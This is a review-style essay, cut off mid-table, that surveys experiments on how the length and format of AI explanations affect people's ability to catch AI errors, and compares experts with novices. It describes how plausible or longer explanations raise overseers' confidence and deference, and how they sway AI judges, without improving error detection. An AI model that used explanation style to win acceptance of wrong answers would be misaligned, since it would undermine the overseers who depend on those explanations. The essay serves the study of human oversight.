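On the LSAT questions, by contrast, students who saw a language model's explanations scored higher than the AI (72.5% against 60%). This counts against Fok and Weld's classification, which lists written reasons for logical reasoning questions among the explanations that don't allow verification. But written reasons alone weren't enough, since students who saw short explanations adapted from a commercial LSAT guide scored only 55.5%.

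One possible cause is that Cohen and colleagues asked the model for a sentence or two on how each answer option related to the argument. Comments on every option let a reader compare them instead of judging the case for one. Similarly, Fok and Weld expect that if the question is which of three maze exits has the shortest route, drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, but drawing all three routes will. Cohen and colleagues say that their experiments can't isolate the cause, because the puzzles and the LSAT questions differed in model, type of explanation and subject.

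### Task features that separate the cases

Explanations helped most clearly with large mazes and LSAT questions, where the answer follows from the material in front of the overseer. A student's exam result or a manager's salary doesn't follow from a table of facts in the same way. But explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles, whose answers also follow from what is on the page. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had to translate sentences back into shapes and positions, which also made the written maze routes laborious. So an explanation seems to help only if it makes checking substantially easier than doing the task. One way to do that is to use the same form as the material, such as lines on a maze or sentences about an argument.

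An explanation also has to give readers information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments, one on spotting fake reviews and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Explanations made people more accurate at spotting fake reviews but hardly helped with the second task, where they added little to what people could already see.

Persuasion could have produced the same improvement on fake reviews, though. People working alone got only 51.1% of them right, according to Berger and colleagues, and anyone that close to chance gains by deferring to a more accurate AI. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence of checking when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

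A capable model may also write explanations that don't help. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had leading language models write hints to help people tell whether a text was by a human or an AI. Models can do this task well, but people who read the hints were right only 51.3% of the time. The hints tended to list signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the text. Participants never saw the model's verdict, so the study doesn't measure overreliance, but it shows that a model's explanations may pass little of its ability on to readers.

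If an explanation can't settle the answer by itself, the overseer may still be able to check it against the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score and could open two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the system's level of certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

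| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used correct or wrong verdicts. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't cause overreliance when people have the evidence at hand. Easy access probably matters, since only 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside pages.

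People with explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. That did no measurable harm in this study, but the researchers had reviewed the explanations and made minor edits to them. Some participants said they spotted the AI's mistakes by noticing where an explanation and the evidence disagreed, which an overseer who reads only the explanation can't do. Overseers would also be more tempted to skip the evidence if the system were wrong on one claim in fifty instead of one in two.

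## What added length does to confidence and accuracy

An experiment that compares an explanation with no explanation doesn't show how long the explanation should be. A 30-word explanation might help as much as a 300-word one, or do less harm. To find out, researchers have to keep the AI's answer the same and vary only the length of the explanation. Few have done this with language models, and the clearest result is that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot wrong answers.

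### Confidence in long and short explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. The questions were trivia and multiple-choice exam questions, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. Participants saw only the model's words, while the researchers also had the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which they treated as the model's own confidence.

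In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time, depending on the model. People who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length. Each question had nine versions of the explanation, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") with three lengths. The shortest explanations had a median of nine words and gave no reason. The middle length had a median of 24 to 34 words, and the longest 64 to 115, depending on the model. Different people saw different explanations for the same answer to each question.

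People were more confident after short explanations than after none, and most confident after long ones. But they gave the right answer the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% with no explanation. The data were about four times as likely if the true rates were the same as if they differed. An overseer who accepts any answer that feels at least 70% likely to be right would therefore accept more answers as explanations got longer, including more wrong ones.

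These participants had little else to judge the answers by. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers, though Steyvers and colleagues don't report whether length affected the two groups differently. Someone who could check the answers might respond to length differently.

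The model's stated certainty was more useful than its reasons. The researchers selected cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

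### Words without new content

Steyvers and colleagues think readers used length as a rough sign of quality. But the long explanations in their study also contained extra reasons, because the researchers produced them simply by not asking the model to be brief. A stricter test would lengthen the explanations without adding any information.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran such a test on reviews of scientific papers. They took ten reviews and wrote a padded version of each, with more words but the same content. According to Steyvers and colleagues, readers found the longer reviews more persuasive and informative. The readers were rating quality and didn't have to decide whether a review was correct, so the trial shows a taste for length and not a failure to catch errors. (The same taste can influence AI models when developers train them on people's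 ratings.)

An explanation doesn't always raise confidence, though. Sun reports a fact-checking experiment with the same three conditions as Warren and colleagues'. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with no explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of the AI's certainty. Length may matter less to people who can look at the evidence themselves.

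*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) had fourteen AI models judge answers that came with either a plausible explanation or a control text, which looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question. Plausible explanations made the models more willing to accept answers, while the control text made them slightly less willing. This suggests that the content of the explanations persuaded these models, rather than the mere presence of one. People may be more easily persuaded by empty text, but experiments on people can only show whether they are by including a similar control.

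### Rules and model internals

Before language models, many explanations were sets of rules or numbers, so their size was easier to control. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens. A rule might be that the system recommends dairy or vegetables if it is raining and the alien is grumpy. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether it would still be right if the alien's circumstances changed.

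The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of each rule, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts the reader had to learn. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on this kind of experiment, found that longer explanations and new concepts both slowed people down. People were also slower when a concept had its own name than when it was spelled out each time. Accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer, but the effect on time was much stronger.

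When people had to use a longer explanation and had no deadline, it mostly slowed them down. A busy overseer may not have the extra time. The rules were also correct by definition, like the guidance in most education research, so people only had to check whether a recommendation followed from them. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody would have prior knowledge, which means the study could not compare experts with novices.

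In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment, such as its size. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others saw a "clear" model, which also displayed the weight of each feature. When the model was badly wrong, people who saw the clear model were less likely to correct it, even though designers often assume that this kind of openness helps people notice mistakes.

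The researchers suspected information overload, meaning that people busy with the model's arithmetic failed to notice that the apartment was unusual. They tested this in a fourth experiment by pointing out the unusual features to some participants. Among those who got no such prompt, people with the clear model again corrected fewer large mistakes. In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear model with eight features, the display with the most information, made the least accurate price estimates. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the repeated finding about large mistakes.

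### Splitting advice into parts

A November 2026 experiment found a similar loss with a modern language model. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Everyone saw the car's photos, its specifications and the AI's overall verdict. The researchers then varied two kinds of detail:

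- *Finer granularity* meant also showing the verdict the AI reached from the photos alone and the one it reached from the specifications alone.
- *Explanations* meant adding one or two sentences of reasons, 10 to 60 words in all, to each verdict on the screen.

Some people got neither kind of detail, some got one and some got both. The AI was right about 75% of the cars. The table shows how often people followed the AI's correct advice and how often they overrode its wrong advice. The second measure is the catch rate, which the researchers call corrective overriding.

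| | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Both kinds of detail made people follow correct advice more often. Finer granularity also significantly reduced the catch rate, by 6.1 points, while explanations had no detectable effect on it (an estimated fall of 2.3 points). Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the two estimates are close enough that the true effects could be the same. The results therefore don't show that explanations are safer than separate verdicts.

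Accuracy rose from 61.8% with neither kind of detail to 66.9% with both, but people would have scored 75% by agreeing with all the advice. d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell good advice from bad, rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38, so people mainly agreed more often.

People seem to have treated agreement between the photo verdict and the specification verdict as confirmation, which explains this result better than overload does. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them cut the catch rate from 37.5% to 25%. When they disagreed, the display held just as much information, yet the catch rate barely moved (46.2% and 46.7%). Agreement was not a sign of accuracy here, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both cases. In a real system it might be, and following it would then be sensible. But all three verdicts came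 from one model, which can make the same mistake in each.

### The search for a full curve

If too little detail confuses novices and too much distracts experts, then accuracy should rise and then fall as explanations get longer, with an earlier peak for experts. No experiment has measured accuracy across the range from short to long explanations for both groups, though two from 2026 come closest.

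Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject changes to a program. Each used three versions of an AI reviewer. One gave only a recommendation, another added comments averaging 320 words, and the third added a further 473 words on average, which appeared when people pointed at highlighted code.

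| | Agreed with the AI | Trust (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 66.7% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| With comments | 89.2% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| With comments and notes in the code | 77.5% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

Agreement with the AI peaked at the middle level of detail, while trust kept rising as detail increased. The AI's recommendation was always right, so each disagreement was a false alarm. There were 23 false alarms with the fullest version and 11 with the middle one. The researchers suggest that more detail gives people more to object to. That could be useful when the AI is wrong, but this study couldn't test it. The drop in agreement from the middle version to the fullest wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and a fault in the shuffling paired some code changes with some versions too often.

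Many people also can't have read all of the fullest version. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, it would take more than three minutes, before looking at the code, and people spent less than three minutes on the whole task. In the alien experiments, people needed the explanation to answer at all, and longer ones slowed them down. An overseer can skim, so a longer explanation may take no extra time because the added text goes unread. Gao and colleagues found no sign that particular kinds of developer did better with particular versions, but 34 people are too few to show much either way.

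In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answers were right half the time. Of three groups of 25 people, one saw the answer alone, one saw a summary of the model's reasoning and one saw all of it. Before seeing each answer, participants said how familiar the problem was. The table shows how often they judged the answer correctly.

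| | Answer alone | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

This matches the expertise reversal effect. People who didn't know the answer did better with more reasoning, and people who knew it did worse with the full version. But the averages imply that, in the top row, only about 40 judgements of the answer alone came from people who said they knew it, so a gap of 16 points could easily be chance. People who claimed to know an answer also had to write it down first, which may have changed how they read what followed. And people rated for themselves whether they knew the answer, and were sometimes wrong. The table is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but I wouldn't base an interface design on it.

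### Why longer explanations are also different explanations

An experiment that tests three lengths can show that the middle one worked best of the three, but not which length is best overall. In the code review experiment, the best length could be anywhere between a bare recommendation and almost 800 words. If novices did best with 400 words and experts with 150, an experiment with those three versions could easily find that the 320-word version worked best for both groups. Many experiments compare only two conditions. Kim and colleagues, for instance, varied whether people saw an explanation, but not how long it was.

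*Engaging with AI* (2025) estimates the "information load" of six kinds of help, including written explanations, visual explanations and displays of the AI's confidence. Visual explanations and confidence displays significantly improved accuracy, but asking people for feedback did not. Because each level of load is also a different kind of help, these results don't show how length alone affects accuracy. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) has the same problem. Texts and bar charts held people's attention for longer than highlighting did and also changed more minds, but the difference in minds changed could be due to the time spent reading or to the format.

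Even within one format, a longer explanation usually contains claims that a shorter one doesn't. The notes in the code review experiment cited particular lines and described how each problem affected the recommendation. If one of those claims was unconvincing, people may have objected to that claim rather than to the length. Content can matter even when length hardly changes. In one radiology experiment, formats of similar length had opposite effects.

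Statistically adjusting for word count doesn't solve the problem. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) points out that mentioning a benefit, or what other people choose, makes an explanation longer. Adjusting for length would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Marusich and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which telling a model to write less can make its text less persuasive.

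A better experiment would start with a list of, say, ten true and relevant reasons and show each person a random selection of one, two, four, seven or all ten. Each reason would appear in explanations of every length, and a padded version of the shortest explanation would show the effect of adding words without adding reasons. The AI would also have to be wrong often enough to measure how often people catch its errors. The explanations for its wrong answers would have to vary in the same way.

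Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 35% takes roughly 1,470 judgements of wrong outputs per group, at the usual levels of significance and power and assuming the judgements are independent. If each person sees four errors, as in the used-car experiment, that is about 370 people per group, or 3,700 across five lengths and two levels of expertise. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (November 2026), a paper on explaining predictions with typical examples, still called for formal tests of how an explanation's size affects people's performance and response time.

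## Experiments comparing experts and novices

No one has run an experiment like that, but several smaller ones have compared people with different levels of expertise. To show a reversal, a study has to give both groups the same task, with and without the extra detail, and find that the detail helps novices and harms experts, not just that it helps novices more. Most of the studies lack one of the groups or conditions needed to show this.

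### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, one with the public and one with doctors. In the first, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). Each person judged 12 photographs, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right about ten of them.

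Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, a third also saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and a fourth also read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
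|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. This pattern would be expected if the four kinds differed mainly in how strongly they made people agree with the AI. It also fits the prediction that novices would gain mostly by accepting more correct outputs.

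In one case, the AI mistook a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole with an unusual appearance, for a melanoma. It noted in its written explanation that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so a lay reader would have had little reason to object. Xu and colleagues found that the AI rarely invented features in its explanations. More often, it cited real medical criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. A reader who has been told about an "irregular border" may see one in an ambiguous photograph.

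Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. Even among explanations the dermatologists rated poorly, lay people did 11.7 points better with written ones than with heatmaps when the AI was right. Lay people therefore seem to have responded more to the written format than to the quality of the explanations. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

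The AI's help mainly kept people from mistaking harmless moles (nevi) for melanomas, and did little to help them find melanomas. Across all four kinds of help, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on nevi and 6.1 points overall. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those must have risen by only about one point.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Written explanations gave lay people a larger overall gain than prediction alone because the AI was usually right. Suppose people would respond in the same way to an AI of any accuracy *p*. Explanations then do better on average when

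13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) > 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

This simplifies to 4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), so explanations are better when *p* is above 6.5/11.3, or about 57.5%. In the experiment, *p* was 83.3%, which gives explanations an advantage of 2.9 points, matching the difference in the table.

With either kind of help from an AI that is right 57.5% of the time, though, these people would do about 1.3 points worse than on their own. Prediction alone improves on unaided judgement when the AI is right more than 62.9% of the time, and written explanations do so above 61.2%. On these figures, explanations would give higher average accuracy than prediction alone whenever the AI was accurate enough to help.

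The break-even accuracy is uncertain, partly because each person saw only two wrong predictions. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated that explanations added 4.8 points to the loss when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). If the extra gain when the AI is right stays at 4.8 points, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 66% across that interval. The overall differences between the four kinds of help weren't statistically significant. People might also follow a less accurate AI less readily, and then the formula wouldn't apply.

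Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. Over 1,000 judgements with an AI that is right 83.3% of the time, explanations would add about 40 correct answers in cases where the AI was right and remove about 11 in cases where it was wrong. If most of the 11 lost answers were melanomas that people dismissed as harmless, and most of the 40 gained were harmless moles that they no longer worried about, a health service might reasonably prefer showing the AI's prediction alone.

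### Physicians and medical students

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' practice, looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. This task was much harder than judging moles. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, they did so 21.5 percentage points more often.

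The physicians gained most from prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written explanations (17.7 points). This may be a reversal, but the 8.1-point difference wasn't significant (p = 0.268) and could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with only about 19 in each.

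*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main figures seem not to have changed. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 points for lay people and 17.7 and 25.8 for physicians, and notes that the physicians' difference wasn't significant. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages but overstates how firm the finding is.

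Wrong AI predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of help they had. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protected them, but a simpler explanation is that accuracy of 11.5% can't fall very far. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could fall much further.

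The two groups also did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues had 320 medical students do the physicians' task. They used "deferential" for participants who got cases right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than physicians (p = 0.037), and also higher among people with less expertise in skin disease. This is better evidence that expertise protects people from deferring to the AI, because everyone did the same task.

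But the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A student who can't recognise a rare disease will get it wrong when the AI does, whether or not the student trusts the AI. The stricter definition of overreliance, switching from a right answer to a wrong one, would separate the two. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). People who need the most help may well be the easiest to mislead, but this measure can't show that, because it can count their lack of skill as deference.

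Written explanations seemed to help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018). When the AI was wrong, the other kinds of help weakened this correlation, but written explanations did not. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good calibration, because physicians can all be far too confident and still show one if the better diagnosticians are the most confident. Still, physicians who are less sure about the cases they are likely to get wrong are more likely to refer those patients to a specialist.

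### Showing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's help. In each experiment, half the participants judged a photograph before seeing the help. The other half saw the photograph and the help together, gave an answer, and could then reconsider after the help disappeared.

The order made almost no difference to final accuracy, with gaps of 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, neither significant. Seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. The deferential share of lay people rose by 8.4 points on average, though not significantly. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who got written explanations. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Xu says that explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" in physicians.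 With about 19 physicians per condition, that 19-point rise is three or four people.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research on diagnostic software that seems to conflict with this finding. Suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Both findings could be right. If people follow early advice more closely, they will be more accurate when the advice is usually good, but they will also catch fewer of its errors. Designers who have people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are trying to help them catch more of its errors, but may reduce overall accuracy.

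### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that experts can benefit from detail. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of diagnostic challenges.

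One group worked without AI. The other three had advice from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different format. The first format was a bare answer, though it often restated the case or gave a brief reason. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each. The third gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

| | Bare answer | List of alternatives | Step-by-step reasons |
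|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

People did 7.2 points better with step-by-step reasons than with the bare answer (p = 0.040), and 9.7 points better than with the list (p = 0.004). Neither the bare answer nor the list was significantly better than no AI. The list was slightly longer than the step-by-step reasons, so length alone can't explain the difference between them.

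One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had been blind in one eye for years and now had a mass behind it and others in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. GPT-4's list of five diagnoses began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include the right one. The step-by-step version gave the right diagnosis, on the grounds that her long-standing blindness suggested a disease that had started in the eye. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

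That could explain why radiologists followed wrong advice so often when it came as a list. They followed a wrong first diagnosis 63.3% of the time even when the comments in the list were correct, compared with 25.0% for a wrong bare answer that came with a correct explanation. These percentages rest on few cases, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong for only seven of the 20 patients in the list format, five with the bare answer and four with step-by-step reasons. The errors weren't always on the same patients, and some may have been harder to spot.

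Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasons helped because radiologists could see where the reasoning went wrong. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasons (30.4%) and with a bare answer (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether its explanation was correct). There is therefore no sign that the reasons helped radiologists catch more wrong diagnoses than a bare answer would have.

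Some of the 7.2 points must have come from the model's higher accuracy instead. GPT-4 was right on one more patient in 20 when it reasoned step by step, and replacing one wrong suggestion with a right one could raise radiologists' accuracy by up to five points. Differences in model accuracy affect the results for the list even more, because its first diagnosis was right 15 points less often than the step-by-step one.

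The researchers tried to remove this confound in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still beat both other formats. When they kept only the patients on whom GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy on those patients was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons. Removing patients makes an effect harder to detect, and the advice mattered most for the patients they removed. But the list did as well as step-by-step reasons on the remaining patients, which suggests that it did badly overall largely because its first diagnosis was more often wrong.

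Spitzer and colleagues also compared general radiologists with subspecialists, whom they assessed only on patients in their own field. Compared with no AI, subspecialists gained 13.0 points from step-by-step reasons (p = 0.003), 7.9 from the bare answer (p = 0.057) and 3.7 from the list (p = 0.351). Radiologists with more and fewer than 12 years' experience also showed similar patterns. So there is no sign that detailed reasons hurt the radiologists who knew most. However, the experiment is a limited test of expertise because it included no novices, and every group of radiologists was less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

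*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) also found a benefit from explanations. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible melanomas with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and didn't change for 22.

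### X-rays read by radiologists and other doctors

In another experiment, 222 doctors, some of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine, diagnosed patients from the same X-rays with the help of correct advice. Sometimes the advice came with marks on the X-ray showing the relevant area. The marks raised the non-radiologists' accuracy to about the radiologists' level, but had no significant effect on the radiologists. Only the non-radiologists rated advice more highly when it came with marks.

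The marks appear to have helped experts less, but even that is uncertain. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, and their main statistical model didn't test whether the benefit differed between them. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true effects are similar. Accuracy was also high on most of the X-rays, which left radiologists little room to improve. On the hardest one, the marks seemed to help radiologists too. Because the advice was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether marks in the wrong place would mislead either group.

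de Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More?*, did include wrong advice, in an experiment on broken forearms in children. Eleven doctors and ten medical students used two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and defended them with reasons, while the other let people compare several possibilities and gave feedback on each. Switching between the systems didn't affect doctors and students significantly differently. On cases with wrong advice, students seemed to do relatively better with the single recommendation and doctors with the comparison, but 21 people are far too few to establish that.

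### Tutors and birdwatchers

In Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, people judged whether a tutor's praise was effective. Lay people seemed to gain more from the AI's advice than trained tutors did. The AI's label raised lay people's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, to 74.2%, and tutors' by 0.7 points, to 70.3%, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.341). Chen and colleagues say tutors overrode correct advice more often than lay people did.

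Adding written reasons to the label improved tutors' accuracy, if anything, more than lay people's (by 2.3 points and 0.6 points), though the overall gain was not significant. Overreliance rose by 9 points among tutors and about 4 among lay people. With only a label, tutors accepted significantly fewer wrong outputs than lay people did. With written reasons, tutors accepted 75.0% of wrong outputs and lay people 79.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The reasons may have made the tutors less sceptical.

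Persuasion fits these results better than overload, because both groups agreed more often while d′ changed little, from 0.41 to 0.34 for tutors and from 0.42 to 0.37 for lay people (calculated from the group averages). However, the experiment provides little evidence about expertise, because the tutors were no better than the lay people at the task without AI.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared groups with a much clearer gap in expertise. The researchers tested 136 people on bird identification and used the scores to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Everyone then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right about six of them. The AI explained its answers either in words or with pictures of similar birds, and some of the explanations were wrong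 even when the answer was right.

When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, a correct explanation did more to change non-experts' minds than experts'. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, experts were much more likely to keep their own answer. The second comparison uses the strict definition of overreliance, so it is better evidence than the skin disease experiment that expertise protects people from it. With AI help, experts did better than the AI alone, and non-experts did slightly worse (43–46%, depending on the form of explanation). But everyone saw some form of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either group would have done better with only the AI's prediction.

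### Building a house with a robot

The clearest reversal appears in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), in which 30 people each built a house in Minecraft three times while a software robot gathered and made materials. They built it once with no explanation of the robot's behaviour, once with a short phrase describing what it was doing, and once with a diagram of the rules it was following. The researchers then divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how long each had earlier taken to build the house alone.

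Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation. The diagram didn't give them the same benefit, and they were significantly slower with it than with the phrase. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display showed the robot's estimate of what they were doing as well as its own rules.

In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. Both forms of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, and the diagram also helped them predict its next move. The builders rated the robot as more intelligent when they could see the diagram. So people can understand an AI system better, and think more highly of it, without working any better with it. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do, so the time they spent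 on the explanations was wasted.

Players in this experiment were timed on a building task and did not accept or reject anything, so it was not an oversight task. Taking longer because of an explanation counted as worse performance, though it may help a radiologist make a better decision. The explanations were also always true, because the researchers had written the robot's rules. The researchers decided to compare experts with novices only after seeing that the building times formed two clusters, and even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

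A later experiment didn't clearly repeat the result. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people, most of them experienced gamers, played a cooking game with a trained AI partner. Those who saw or heard explanations of what the partner was doing scored 114 on average, compared with 125 for those who didn't, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.136). They also seemed to improve faster from one session to the next, again not significantly. There were too few inexperienced players to test whether the effect reversed for them.

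Reported workload didn't differ significantly between the groups, which counts against overload as the reason for the lower scores. The explanations were also less reliable than in Minecraft, because the partner could switch plans a moment after announcing one. One player noticed the partner's actions contradicting its messages and began to watch its actions instead. Another didn't notice the written messages until the last session.

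Experts can also choose to skip explanations. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explored data on Titanic passengers using charts that showed how much each fact about a passenger affected a model's prediction. The novices studied the charts thoroughly, while the experts skimmed them and looked mainly for information relevant to their own hypotheses. The novices then answered 80.9% of questions about the data and model correctly, compared with 74.2% for the experts. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, and nobody worked without the charts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they helped. But if experts usually skim, long explanations may take less of their time than in the Minecraft study, and may also be less useful for catching errors.

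### Which results show a reversal

The table includes the experiments that compared an AI's help with and without added detail. The results for added detail are relative to the AI's answer alone or, in the robot experiment, to no explanation.

| Task | People | Added detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging moles | 623 lay people | Written explanation | Larger gain when the AI was right, larger loss when it was wrong |
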